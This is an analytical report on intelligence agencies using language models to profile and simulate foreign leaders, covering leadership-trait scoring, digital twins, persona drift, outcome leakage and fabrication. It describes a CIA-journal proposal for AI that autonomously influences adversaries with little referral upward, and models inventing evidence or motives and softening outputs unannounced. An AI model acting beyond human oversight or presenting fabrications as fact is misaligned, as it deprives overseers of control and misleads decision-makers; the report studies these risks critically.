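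It is also unclear how much of the forecast came from a language model. Rhombus combines more than 5,000 streams of data, including satellite images and news in 250 languages, and a language model may only have summarised the results.

### China and Britain

*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), published by the security company Recorded Future, is the fullest public study of another country's use of language models. It covers China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and draws on military newspapers, research papers, patents and purchasing records. These sources are better evidence of interest and spending than of daily use. Haver concludes that the PLA has probably bought generative AI for intelligence purposes, but that it is unclear how far the PLA will adopt the technology or how well this will work.

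Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in military purchasing records. Only three appeared to be actual or attempted purchases for intelligence work. One buyer wanted a model to analyse internet data, answer questions and write reports. Another wanted early warning of infectious disease, and a shipbuilding institute wanted tools for scientific and technical intelligence. Fifteen more cases were plausible, but the documents had too little detail to confirm them.

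The most ambitious patent comes from a research institute of a state-owned arms manufacturer, which applied for it in 2024. The institute would train a model on reports from spies, intercepted signals, satellite images and public sources, then give it ready-made prompts for different jobs. Each prompt contains a role, an instruction, some context, the input data and the form of the answer. In one, the model plays a strategic analyst who looks for hidden patterns and threats and writes risk assessments. In the patent's title, understanding "intentions" seems to mean understanding what China's own commanders want, so that the model can meet their requirements. A patent does not show that the system it describes works.

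The nearest Chinese equivalent to a forecasting tool comes from TRS, a company that claims to have supplied several military customers, including the PLA's National Defense University, with a model for analysing public sources. In March 2025 it advertised a separate simulation model, built with technology from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, to predict how international crises escalate and how countries might react to an intervention. Haver did not check sellers' technical claims and warns that sellers have an incentive to exaggerate. None of the patents and likely purchases that Haver lists is for a simulated leader.

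Chinese military researchers have voiced doubts much like those of American officials. One team built a model for military intelligence on Llama, Meta's freely downloadable model, but wrote in 2024 that current language models invented too much for direct use with public sources. Those models are now old. Police university researchers worried that ChatGPT would bring "Western capitalist values" into Chinese intelligence work. Haver sees a similar danger in models trained to conform to Communist Party ideology, which could make Chinese analysis less objective.

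Documents from another Chinese company, GoLaxy, do concern named foreign politicians. Researchers at Vanderbilt University, who drew attention to them in August 2025, say the documents show that GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and of more than 2,000 American political figures and opinion leaders. GoLaxy denied specially collecting data on US officials. Much of the material describes tailored propaganda, so the profiles look more useful for persuading people than for estimating what they will decide. The two purposes overlap, because persuading a politician requires some idea of what that politician wants.

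Much less is public about Britain. Semafor reports that MI6, the foreign intelligence service, was already using AI in 2024. Richard Moore, who led MI6 until 2025, told the SCSP conference that AI greatly shortens the time between collecting battlefield information and acting on it. Neither account describes a specific British tool or mentions assessing leaders.

### Proposals that go beyond analysis

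Some American intelligence officers want to change what analysts produce as well as how fast they produce it. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that the US agencies could become obsolete before they notice. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes that analysts deliver a searchable record of their work in place of a short finished report. The record would keep the explanations they considered and the biases they suspected in their sources, most of which readers never see today. This could help readers evaluate judgments about leaders. With such a record, a reader in 2022 could have seen which French conclusions rested on the assumption that Putin knew his army was too small.

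A far more radical plan appeared in December 2025 in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) proposes that teams of people and AI systems "persistently shape adversary behavior while avoiding direct confrontation". A team would design subtle interventions, watch how the adversary responds, and adjust. A retired CIA officer and two strategists from the agency's digital directorate wrote the paper, which carries a notice that their views are not official policy.

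Grunspan and colleagues set out three phases. AI first automates routine work while people check its output. It then becomes a collaborator that combines many kinds of data and helps develop hypotheses. In the last phase, it monitors world events and "autonomously detects and exploits opportunities to influence adversarial behavior". They admit that this depends on substantial technical advances. They say that people would oversee the AI and make the final decisions, but elsewhere they want teams to act quickly without referring decisions to their superiors. These aims conflict, especially since secretly influencing a foreign government can amount to covert action, which the CIA carries out at the president's direction.

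Grunspan and colleagues want AI to "synthesize new data to fill gaps" in the middle phase, a proposal that deserves more attention than their paper gives it. Filling a gap in a series of shipping figures may be harmless if everyone knows which figures are estimates. In leadership analysis, the missing information is often the leader's intention, and a model that fills that gap has produced a guess that readers could later mistake for a report.

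In the main published objection, *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, the intelligence writer Charles Russo (2026) argues that the plan blurs the lines separating analysis from policy and from operations against the target. US analysts are supposed to inform decisions without recommending them, and ICD 203, the directive on analytic standards, forbids shaping analysis for advocacy. Russo accepts AI that tests assumptions or makes uncertainty clearer, but he warns that influence could become part of what "intelligence" means.

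Analysts have never kept assessment entirely separate from advice. The Camp David profiles pointed out where a negotiator might have leverage over Anwar Sadat, and some visit pieces suggested a bargain. In those cases, however, the president decided how to act on the analysts' descriptions. Under the new plan, the same team would assess a leader, intervene and then judge the result.

That arrangement would also make the forecasts harder to check. Suppose a team gives a 70 percent chance that a leader will close a border, tries to dissuade him through a trusted adviser, and the border stays open. The team can't tell whether the intervention worked or he was never going to close it. Joe Biden's call to Putin in April 2021 left the same doubt, but it was one call by a president. A system that intervened all the time would leave hardly any cases without intervention to test its forecasts against,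 and its operators would be tempted to count every quiet outcome as a success.

### The case for adoption

The strongest argument for adopting language models is the volume of material analysts receive. William Burns, the CIA's director until January 2025, said that better models had helped analysts digest an "avalanche" of public information and process secret reports. Suppose an analyst receives 400 new items each morning, ten of which matter, and has time to read 80. If she chooses at random, she will find two of the ten on average. If a model puts nine of them among the 80 most promising items, she will find nine. Experienced analysts choose much better than at random, so the real gain would be smaller. The item the model misses may also be an unusual one that matters most, although analysts who cannot read everything already miss some items.

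No agency can keep a team of specialists for every president, let alone for every minister who might succeed one. A model that could translate and read a small country's local press every day might be most useful for assessing leaders who get little attention until there is a coup or a summit.

When a leader makes an unexpected speech at night during a crisis, officials may want to know within the hour what he said and whether it departs from his earlier statements. Linda Weissgold, who retired in 2023 as the CIA's deputy director for analysis, told Bajak that older AI tools were already alerting analysts to important developments outside working hours. A language model could also compare the new speech with the leader's last fifty.

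Some proposals would use models to widen the range of explanations that analysts consider. Mulchandani wanted them for brainstorming, and Chinese military researchers suggested in 2023 that they could generate varied scenarios and help analysts avoid cognitive biases. In late 2021, for example, a model could have written the best case that Putin was bluffing and the best case that he would invade, each in a few minutes. Junior analysts may hesitate to argue against the office view, but they could use a model to present the opposing case without risking their careers. War-gaming, which Weissgold expected to be a "killer app", could also help, because a player responding to an opponent's move may discover an option that nobody had written down.

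Brigadier General David Elsen, an intelligence officer at the US command for the Indo-Pacific, told the SCSP conference that failing to adopt AI was riskier than adopting it. Analysts working without language models misjudged the Soviet Union in 1962 and Putin in 2022, so a fair test would compare analysts who use a model with analysts who don't.

Most of the public evidence for these benefits comes from officials who support adoption and companies that sell the tools. Bajak's best figures are from Sable Spear, a 2019 project in which Rhombus Power searched for people trafficking fentanyl from China. The company found twice as many companies and 400 percent more people in illegal or suspicious trade than human analysts had found alone. These figures count suspects and do not show how many were guilty. Traffickers also have to advertise, ship and take payment, which leaves traces to search,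 whereas a leader may have told nobody his plans.

Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer, compares analysis to a jigsaw puzzle in which somebody keeps stealing pieces and adding others from a different puzzle. Brown also told Bajak in 2024 that language models don't reason, which now looks wrong. His comparison still applies, because good reasoning cannot recover information that nobody has or reliably expose a well-made falsehood.

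For now, the case for using language models to sort, translate and suggest alternatives is much stronger than the case for using them as virtual leaders to predict what the real ones will do. Weissgold doubted that any president would accept "the black box just told me so" as an explanation. An analyst who uses a model to find an important sentence in a speech can show the president that sentence. An analyst who uses a virtual leader to predict an attack still has to find evidence that the real leader has decided to attack.

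## From a leader's words to a profile or a simulated leader

Leaders rarely sit for personality tests, so political psychologists estimate their personality and beliefs from what they say, a practice known as assessment at a distance. Researchers count certain kinds of words or statements in speeches and interviews and turn the counts into scores. Language models can now do much of the counting. They can also answer questions in the role of the leader, as the CIA's chatbot does. Both methods depend heavily on the leader's recorded words, so they are less reliable when the leader has kept a plan secret or somebody else wrote the speech.

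### Scoring a leader at a distance

The political scientist Margaret Hermann developed Leadership Trait Analysis (LTA), which scores seven traits: belief in one's ability to control events, need for power, self-confidence, conceptual complexity, focus on tasks over relationships, bias towards one's own group, and distrust of others. Conceptual complexity is roughly how far a leader sees shades of grey. Words such as "possibly", "trend" and "for example" count as high complexity, and words such as "absolutely" and "irreversible" as low. The score is

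$$\text{conceptual complexity}=\frac{\text{high-complexity words}}{\text{high-complexity words}+\text{low-complexity words}}$$

A leader who uses 54 high-complexity and 36 low-complexity words scores 54/90, or 0.60. That score means little without other leaders' scores for comparison. The University at Albany's Leadership Analysis and Influence Operations Laboratory, which studies the kind of leadership analysis that US and allied intelligence agencies do, has published scores for more than 700 leaders.

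Operational code analysis measures a leader's beliefs about politics. It grew out of Nathan Leites's studies of the Soviet leadership in the early 1950s, and Stephen Walker and other political scientists later turned it into numerical indices. A coder looks for statements in which somebody acts towards somebody else, then marks each action as cooperative (supporting, promising, rewarding) or hostile (opposing, threatening, punishing). Statements about other people and countries show how the leader sees the world, and those about the leader's own side show how he prefers to behave.

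The index of how friendly the leader thinks the political world is uses only the statements about others:

$$P_1=\frac{\text{cooperative}-\text{hostile}}{\text{cooperative}+\text{hostile}}$$

If 28 of a leader's 40 references to others are cooperative and 12 are hostile, the index is (28 − 12)/40, or 0.40 on a scale from −1 to +1, which is a moderately friendly view. If 10 of the references to his own side are cooperative and 30 are hostile, the same formula gives −0.50. This leader would be describing a fairly friendly world in which he himself mostly opposes, threatens and punishes.

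Forty references is a small sample. If they were independent draws from everything the leader might have said, the 95 percent interval around 0.40 would run from about 0.12 to 0.68. But politicians repeat their favourite lines, so the real uncertainty is larger. A drop from 0.40 to 0.25 between two speeches could easily be noise.

*The State of the Art in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Ozkececi-Taner and Wehner, 2025) calls the two methods "pivotal" to understanding leaders' role. But the scores describe a disposition, so an analyst who wants a forecast also needs evidence that leaders with such scores tend to act in a particular way. Much of the research starts from past decisions. White's *Profiling the President*, for instance, uses both methods to explain Donald Trump's nationalistic foreign policy. Finding a trait that fits a known decision is much easier than predicting the decision. The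 Albany laboratory is attempting the harder task in a project that tests whether the rhetoric of three Middle Eastern terrorist groups predicts their next attacks.

A study can be called a "leadership trait analysis" without counting the leader's words. In *A leadership trait analysis of U.S. vice president JD Vance*, Immelman and Heck (2026) assessed Hermann's seven traits by filling in an inventory from biographies and media reports. They rated Vance high on distrust of others and moderately high on conceptual complexity. Those ratings partly reflect what journalists and biographers think of him, so they are not comparable with scores from his speeches.

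### Rules or a language model?

Hand-coding thousands of speeches takes too long, so most researchers use software. The standard program for LTA is Profiler Plus, developed by Michael Young, who directs the Albany laboratory. It applies written rules about words and the words around them. A rule for threats, for instance, has to distinguish "we threatened them" from "they threatened us". The same text always gets the same score, and when a score looks wrong, someone can trace it to the rule that produced it. But the rules miss irony and unforeseen phrasing, and each language needs its own set.

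Researchers used the automated LTA scheme for about two decades before anyone published a check of its accuracy. In *Faith Renewed* (2024), LoSasso and Young checked the scheme's complexity scores and produced a revised version that was roughly twice as accurate. Across 44,173 documents, the old and new scores correlated at 0.73. They conclude that earlier findings would probably hold up under the new scheme, which is reasonable for studies that average over hundreds of leaders and thousands of texts but less reassuring for a profile built on one speech. If the scores follow a bell curve, a document one standard deviation above average on the old scheme has about a one in seven chance of falling below average on the new one.

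A language model can read a whole sentence in context and follow the same instructions in many languages. Several tests on related tasks are encouraging. *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (American Journal of Political Science, 2026) reports that different models converged on the same estimates of policy positions. On coalition agreements, their estimates fitted theoretical predictions significantly better than traditional hand-coding did. *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'* (2025) reports that automated coders matched or beat people at coding motives such as the need for power, which also feature in leadership profiles, and cut coding time by more than 99 percent. That study was not about political leaders, though, and agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because models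 trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) is probably the closest test to operational code analysis. Four older open models had to identify who was acting on whom in a sentence, whether the action was cooperative or hostile, and which of 15 labels, such as "threaten" or "aid", fitted it best. With the relevant coding rules and examples retrieved for them, the models scored 0.55 to 0.67 on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong labels and missed cases and reaches 1 for perfect coding. On a simpler task with two labels, they scored 0.77 to 0.85. The friendliness index needs only two labels, so a model might be good enough for it but still poor at finer distinctions.

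Even random errors distort the index. If a coder misreads 15 percent of the cooperative references as hostile and 15 percent of the hostile ones as cooperative, the counts change from 28 and 12 to about 25.6 and 14.4, and the index falls from 0.40 to 0.28. Such errors pull every leader's index towards zero and make leaders look more alike than they are. One-sided errors can distort the index more. If the coder instead misreads only six sarcastic references to "our dear partners" as cooperative, the index rises from 0.40 to 0.70.

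What a language model has learned about a speaker may also affect its coding. It might code an ambiguous sentence as a threat if it comes from Vladimir Putin and as a warning if it comes from a Danish prime minister. Removing the name helps, but the subject matter often reveals who is speaking.

None of these studies tests a language model on Hermann's traits or the operational code. The Albany laboratory reports that an earlier attempt at cognitive mapping with machine learning failed, and it is now trying written rules. Cognitive mapping charts the causes and effects a leader believes in. The failure is weak evidence about current language models, because the laboratory does not specify which kind of machine learning was used. For now, a team that wants to use a model on a particular leader should first have people code a few hundred of that leader's sentences, then check how often the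 model's coding matches theirs.

### Translation and speechwriters

Most coding schemes were designed for English, but many leaders of interest to intelligence agencies speak other languages. A translator can change a leader's complexity score by rendering the same phrase as "certainly" in one speech and "of course" in another. The University at Albany laboratory warns that machine translation still loses implicit meaning, and that relying on English texts greatly limits which documents analysts can use. It is developing schemes for Russian, Arabic and Mandarin Chinese.

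In scoring, language models may help most by working from a speech's original language. *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) used models to identify which politicians a speaker mentioned and how the speaker felt about them. The results were significantly better on the original text than on a machine translation, even for Hungarian. An agency could therefore have a model code a speech in the original language and use the translation only to show English-speaking readers what each label is based on.

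In any language, a leader's speeches may reflect the speechwriter more than the leader. *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?* (2024) treats American presidents' written speeches as ghostwritten, and cites earlier research that found significant differences between Trump's written messages and his interviews, press conferences and tweets. A sudden change in a leader's score may only mean that he has a new speechwriter. Interviews are usually better evidence of personality, although leaders prepare for those too. Written speeches are still useful for tracking official policy, because officials have usually argued over the wording.

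Some findings about word choice would mislead an analyst who applied them mechanically. In *Linguistic Markers of Destructive Leadership*, Sadler-Smith, Cojuharenco and colleagues (2026) compared campaign speeches by Trump, whom they had already classed as destructive, with speeches by Kamala Harris. They also compared Elizabeth Holmes, who ran the blood-testing company Theranos and whom they had likewise classed as destructive, with Omar Ishrak of the medical device company Medtronic. In both pairs, the destructive leader used "I" more relative to "we", used "they" more, and sounded more negative. But with only two pairs, a marker unrelated to destructiveness would have a 50% chance of differing in the same direction in both. A rise in "I" also need not be a sign of destructive leadership, since Anwar Sadat's use of it grew while he was trying to make peace.

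### How to build a simulated leader

No agency has published a method for simulating a leader, but academic versions show the main steps. *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (Helm, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed example. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a real thing that its operators keep up to date and use to make predictions.

1. Collect the documents. Helm and colleagues used more than three million posts and reposts by members of Congress on X (formerly Twitter), going back to 2011, and updated the collection daily. For a foreign leader, a team would want speeches, interviews and memoirs, and an agency could add intercepts and diplomats' cables. Each document needs a date and a note of who was speaking to whom.
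2. Make them searchable. Software splits long documents into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Helm and colleagues used lists of 768 numbers.
3. Retrieve passages for each question. The software embeds the question too and finds the closest passages, usually by cosine similarity, $\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two lists. The score is 1 when they point in the same direction. Helm and colleagues added only one post to each prompt. A larger system might add dozens of pages.
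4. Write the persona instructions. These tell the model whom to imitate and sometimes describe the person's background, beliefs and style. Helm and colleagues simply told it that it was a US congressperson and gave the name.
5. Ask the question several times. Because the model draws its words partly at random, one answer may be unrepresentative. Helm and colleagues asked each virtual member each question 20 times and averaged the embeddings of the answers.

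Some teams also train the model further on a person's own words, so that the style no longer depends entirely on the prompt.

Each of these steps, including the wording of the instructions, can change the answer. A simulated Menachem Begin would negotiate differently if described in the instructions as "rigid" rather than "rigid until he has a legal text he can defend," so the person who writes that description has already made part of the assessment.

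A more detailed description of a politician does not always improve a simulation. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) gave models either a short list of facts about each politician or a summary of the politician's Wikipedia article. Two smaller models tended to do better with the summary, while the larger ones did slightly better with the short list.

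A model may also refuse to generate what the real person would say. Helm and colleagues had to discard answers in which the model declined to write a post, for example because it would not produce defamatory or harassing content. They discarded none for most members, but 95 out of 100 for one. A simulation of a leader who threatens his neighbours could likewise refuse to answer, or it could soften the threat without any sign that it had done so.

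Repeated runs measure how consistent a model's answers are, not how likely the real leader is to act as the model predicts. In the European Parliament study, the models gave the same vote in all three runs in 87 percent of cases, which was more often than the best model was right. Running the best model again would not have exposed most of its mistakes.

### Sounding like a leader and choosing like one

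People who test simulated leaders can mean three things by "realistic". They may mean that the model sounds like the leader, with the same vocabulary, favourite themes and manner, that it states the leader's known positions correctly, or that it chooses as the leader would in a new situation. Forecasts depend on the third, but the first two are far easier to test.

A model can reproduce a leader's style and official position and still get the leader's choice wrong. Two presidents could give exactly the same speeches about a neighbouring country when one has secretly decided to invade and the other is bluffing. A simulation built on the speeches would be the same for both, so it must be wrong about one of them. To tell them apart, the team would need a document that differs between the two cases, such as an order to a general or a record of a private conversation.

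Models are already good at sounding like particular people. Kreutner and colleagues cite research by Herbold and others in which people often found answers from a model imitating a politician more authentic than the politician's own. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a simple program picked the correct author of a post from 43 simulated personas 32.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.3 percent by chance. The personas were clearly distinct from one another, but this does not show that any of them resembled a real person. Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues note in *Back in Style* (2026) that matching a persona's measured style does not necessarily make the result sound natural.

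Helm and colleagues ran a stricter test with real politicians. They gave the model the first 20 characters of a genuine post, had it write the rest, and used a statistical test to compare generated posts with real ones. For 16 of 100 members of Congress, the generated posts were at least as hard to distinguish from real posts as two sets of real posts were from each other. The researchers made the task easier by also giving the model an older post chosen for its similarity to the real one, which strongly hinted at the subject. An analyst who asks about a new crisis may have no such post to retrieve.

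The Digital Presidents project, led by researchers at Xiamen University in China with partners at the University at Albany, comes closer to leadership analysis. It aims to test how well language models with retrieval can imitate national presidents by comparing the imitations with real speeches on measures that include LTA and operational code analysis. The laboratory lists the project as current and has posted no results. Good scores would show that the model reproduces the traits and beliefs that a leader displays in public. But a program that replayed old speeches at random would also score very well, even though it could not make decisions.

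Most evidence on stated positions comes from ordinary people. Kreutner and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Park and others, who built simulated people from long interviews. On a standard survey, the simulations matched participants' answers about 85 percent as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. That is impressive, but foreign leaders do not give intelligence analysts long interviews about their values, and their public answers are partly meant to influence the people who will analyse them.

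A simulated speaker can contradict positions it has just stated. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated local public meetings and checked whether speakers' votes matched the stances they had expressed. One fine-tuned GPT model scored only 0.70 out of 1 on this measure.

### Simulated politicians and real votes

A vote is a real choice with a public record, so parliaments and courts offer the best available tests. Kreutner and colleagues asked models to predict how 710 members of the European Parliament had voted on 47 proposals in 2024, 27,770 decisions in all. Each prompt described the politician and included speeches for and against the proposal, with names and parties removed. The best model's F1 score was 0.793, weighted by how common each kind of vote was.

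About 77 percent of the real votes were in favour, so always answering "for" would have scored 0.666. The model's score of 0.793 is a real improvement on that, but a modest one. The member's national party was the most useful fact in the prompt. When the researchers replaced the speeches with versions that argued the opposite, the score of a simpler set-up fell only from 0.772 to 0.753. The model seems to have learned mainly how people from a given party vote, which may be little help in predicting a president who gives the orders and has no party whip to follow.

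The model did worst on the far-left and far-right groups and almost never predicted an abstention. It backed 43 of the 47 proposals when it had no politician to imitate. These failures are worrying for leadership analysis because agencies care most about leaders who do what a moderate politician would not, or who put off deciding.

Helm and colleagues used virtual members of the US Congress to predict votes without asking them directly how they would vote. They asked each virtual member 20 questions about each of 13 bills and compared the members' answers. A separate program then predicted that a member would vote the same way as the members with the most similar answers had voted. Its median accuracy was 87 percent, against 62 percent when it compared the retrieved posts instead of the answers. On some bills, though, it did worse than assuming that everyone would vote with their party.

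The 87 percent figure also depends on information that leadership analysts don't have. The program learned from other members' real votes on the same bill, but an analyst assessing whether Russia's president will invade Ukraine has no set of decisions by other people facing the same choice. The researchers also reported the result from the best of several settings for each bill, which they acknowledge tends to inflate accuracy.

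Predicting votes accurately may not require any understanding. *DRAssist* (2025) describes an older statistical model that correctly predicted 83 percent of individual votes on the US Supreme Court without reading the cases, using only the votes of the other eight justices and the pattern of past votes. The same accuracy from a simulated justice would therefore be weak evidence that the simulation understood the cases or the justice.

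Better reasoning can make a simulation less accurate. In *Judge AI* (2026), a language model decided cases that human judges had also decided, under nearly identical experimental conditions. The model followed the law more accurately than the judges did and behaved much like a group of students, so anyone using it to predict those judges' decisions would have been misled. The European officials who doubted that Putin would invade Ukraine made a similar mistake when they assumed that he saw his army's weakness as clearly as they did.

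### Crisis games with students

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) reports the published test closest to an international crisis. It compared six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, with groups of MBA students in four simulations, which covered the Middle East, tensions between the US and China over Taiwan, the Arctic, and a wildfire in the US. Each group played a country or organisation and chose economic, security and political actions from short menus.

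The models picked the same action as the students between 25 and 54 percent of the time in the first round, but agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent in the second. The menus had three to six options, so random picks would match about 17 to 33 percent of the time. The models may therefore have predicted the students no better than chance in the second round.

The drop is hard to interpret because the students heard and discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, while under the published prompt, the model produces both rounds in one answer. The models may have diverged partly because they lacked information the students had. Each actor also had only one group of students, so the study cannot show how often two groups of people would have agreed.

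It is an even weaker guide to real leaders, because the students were not heads of state and the prompt told the model to act as an intelligence analyst choosing for every country in turn. Solopova and colleagues found that the models usually justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, which is relevant to the later question of Western bias in model answers.

### Persona drift

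A simulated leader can change character during a conversation. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) measured such changes in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, models acting as judges rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. In a third of the conversations, the researchers either did nothing or sent short reminders at fixed points. In the rest, they repeated the full persona, timed reminders by how far the score had moved, or had another model write a correction for whichever behaviour had faded.

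| Treatment | Average score at turn 4 | Average score at turn 28 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| Short reminder at fixed points | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| Full persona repeated at fixed points | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| Tailored correction when the score moved | 26.6 | 18.9 |

Without correction, the symptoms had mostly disappeared by the end. Tailored corrections worked best but did not stop the decline. Repeating the persona when the score had changed was no better overall than repeating it on a schedule.

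Nobody has published a comparable test with a foreign leader, and a simulated leader's politics might fade more slowly or more quickly than a simulated student's symptoms. The possible causes of the fading would apply to leaders too. As a conversation grows, the original instructions become a smaller part of the model's input, and training rewards models for being agreeable. A simulated Begin might start by disputing every clause and end by offering compromises. An American negotiator could mistake that change for evidence that patience works on the real Begin.

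Occasionally asking the simulated leader about his views may not reveal that the model has drifted from its persona. Earlier research that Leins and colleagues cite found that a model can still describe its persona correctly when asked directly, even when its behaviour in ordinary conversation no longer matches it. Starting a new conversation for each important question is an easy precaution that keeps the model close to its instructions, but if those instructions describe the leader wrongly, every new conversation will repeat the error.

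### Why past crises make bad tests

Analysts can test a simulated leader by giving it a past crisis and checking whether it makes the real leader's choice, but the model's training text probably includes the outcome. If a 2026 model is told that it is Putin on 1 February 2022, its training text will include thousands of accounts of the invasion that began three weeks later. It may order the attack because of those accounts. This is outcome leakage, and *Judge AI* warns of the same risk with published court cases.

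Leakage can make a useless system look good. Suppose a team tests a model on 40 past crises, each with two possible outcomes. The model reproduces 24 of the outcomes from its training data and guesses the other 16, getting half right. It scores 32 out of 40, or 80 percent, but would do no better than chance on a new crisis.

Instructing a model to ignore an outcome cannot remove what it learned about that outcome in training. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) asks models to predict the answers of US Supreme Court justices. It builds each justice's profile only from opinions dated before the case, which is a good precaution. It codes those opinions as −1, 0 or +1 on each of 14 tendencies and, in one version, averages the nonzero scores. The prompt then tells the model not to use information from the actual opinion or outcome. But if the model read the opinion during training,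 it may be unable to distinguish recall from inference.

The documents can reveal the outcome too. A biography written in 2023 will dwell on the parts of Putin's life that seem to explain the invasion of Ukraine. A persona description might do the same if its author knows the outcome. The choice of test cases can also give the answer away, because a model that always predicts an attack will do well on a list of famous wars.

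Researchers can avoid much of this by using an older model. Kreutner and colleagues chose Llama 3.1 because its training data ended before the first of the votes they tested. But the test then measures an old model, when an agency wants to know about its current one. Researchers can also test a model on new answers that have been kept private. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) examines whether digital twins of Brazilian citizens can predict their views on policy proposals that they had not previously evaluated. Foreign leaders will not fill in questionnaires, but an agency could use decisions that never became public and that it knows about from secret reporting.

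The cleanest test uses decisions that nobody has made yet. It could work like this:

1. Choose a few dozen leaders and write questions about what each will do in the next one to three months. Include routine decisions, such as whether to attend a summit or replace a minister, and say in advance exactly what will count as each outcome.
2. Save the model version, documents, persona instructions and number of runs before anyone knows the answers.
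3. Record the simulated leader's choices alongside forecasts from analysts who have not seen them, and from a simple rule that nothing will change. Also ask the same model, with the same documents, to forecast the decision without playing the leader.
4. Wait, then score every question, including those about crises that came to nothing.

The most important comparison is with the version without role-play. If it predicts as well as the simulated leader, the useful information comes from the documents and the model's general knowledge, and the persona only makes the answers sound convincing. The team could also substitute a different leader's persona. If the predictions barely change, the simulation has captured little about the individual.

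Agencies would have to test simulations of many leaders for years, keeping an old version of the model running alongside each new one, to learn whether the simulations can predict the decisions that matter most. On a test of 50 questions, a score of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so it would not clearly beat a simple rule that was right 70 percent of the time. Large invasions are too rare to fill a test, and a model that predicts summit attendance well may still fail to predict a war.

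## Confident fabrication, and how it differs from a wrong forecast

Confident fabrication, often called hallucination, occurs when a model presents a false or unsupported statement as fact. This differs from a wrong forecast. If a model gives a 70 percent chance of an attack that never comes, the forecast may still have been good, because events given that chance should fail to happen three times in ten. But if the model supports the forecast by describing a war council that never met, it has fabricated evidence, even if the attack does come. An unsupported statement may turn out to be true by luck, but the analyst had no good reason to rely on it.

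Suppose a model summarises a file on a president who is negotiating a treaty with a neighbour. The file contains one relevant cable, dated 03/05 and sent on 3 May, in which a minister tells an ambassador that the president dislikes the draft. The summary could go wrong in several ways:

| Failure | What the model writes | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Confident fabrication | The president told his cabinet on 4 May that he would leave the talks. (No document mentions this.) | Looking for the document |
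| Honest error | The minister spoke on 5 March. (The model misread the date.) | Comparing the summary with the cable |
| Poor forecast | There is a 90 percent chance that the president will leave the talks by June. (He stays.) | Waiting, then scoring many such forecasts |
| Faithful summary of a false source | According to the minister, the president dislikes the draft. (The minister was lying.) | Investigating the minister |

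The distinction between a fabrication and an ordinary error is not always clear. In the 2024 CSIS test, for example, Claude referred to a non-existent US–Kenya trade negotiation, probably because it presented an old fact as current.

### Events, quotations, sources and motives

An invented event, such as a meeting or a dismissal, is usually the easiest fabrication to catch, because a real one would have left other traces. An invented quotation can do more damage, since analysts treat a leader's exact words as evidence of what he believes. Jerrold Post's team drew conclusions from how often Anwar Sadat said "I", and a few made-up sentences could distort that kind of count. A transcript or recording will usually show whether a quotation is real, if somebody looks for it.

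A language model may cite a cable, article or informant that does not exist. On the public web, a thorough search that finds nothing is good evidence that the model invented the source. It is weaker evidence inside an intelligence agency, where no analyst can see every file. An analyst who can't find a cited cable may assume he isn't cleared to read it.

An invented motive is the hardest fabrication to catch. A model might write, "The president dismissed his defence minister on Tuesday to reassure the army." News reports can confirm the dismissal but can't disprove the motive. Even the president's denial would prove little, because he would have reasons to deny the motive whether or not it was true. The accurate account of the dismissal also makes the motive look as if somebody has checked it.

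Analysts can test a proposed motive against its likely consequences. If the president wanted to reassure the army, he would probably have picked a new minister whom the generals like. If they detest the new minister, that explanation becomes less likely, but the president may have misjudged them. Archives or memoirs sometimes settle such questions decades later, too late for the official who had to act on the assessment.

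People also invent motives, and Mother Jones has collected several examples from American profiles of foreign leaders. One CIA profile attributed Muammar Qaddafi's behaviour to "an approaching or actual midlife crisis", which no event in Libya could have disproved. A 2008 Pentagon study concluded from video footage that Vladimir Putin had Asperger's syndrome and that it affected all his decisions. A reviewer can at least ask a human analyst how she reached such a conclusion, but a model asked the same question will generate another plausible explanation, which may not describe how it produced the first one.

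Fabrication is a problem for one popular way of dividing work between models and analysts. *LLMs to Fill the Void*, a student policy memo by Bokhari, proposes that models do most of the explaining of how and why things happened, so that analysts have more time to forecast what comes next. It also calls for people to check every product for hallucinations before it goes out. That check could catch an invented event, quotation or source, but an invention is most likely to pass when it concerns why something happened.

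### Why models fabricate, and why retrieval only helps

The first cause of fabrication is basic training, in which a language model learns to produce likely text. For well-documented facts, the likely text is usually true. Thousands of pages give the date of Sadat's visit to Jerusalem, but the date on which a deputy minister of a small country met a Russian envoy may appear on one page or none. When a sentence calls for that date, the model may make up a plausible one, because it has learned what dates look like.

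Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), argue that the usual tests encourage the opposite. These tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a model that is only 10 percent sure gains by guessing. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs $k$ points. If the model has a probability $q$ of being right, a guess earns on average

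$$q-k(1-q)$$

while abstaining earns zero. Guessing then pays only when $q$ is greater than $k/(1+k)$. With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure.

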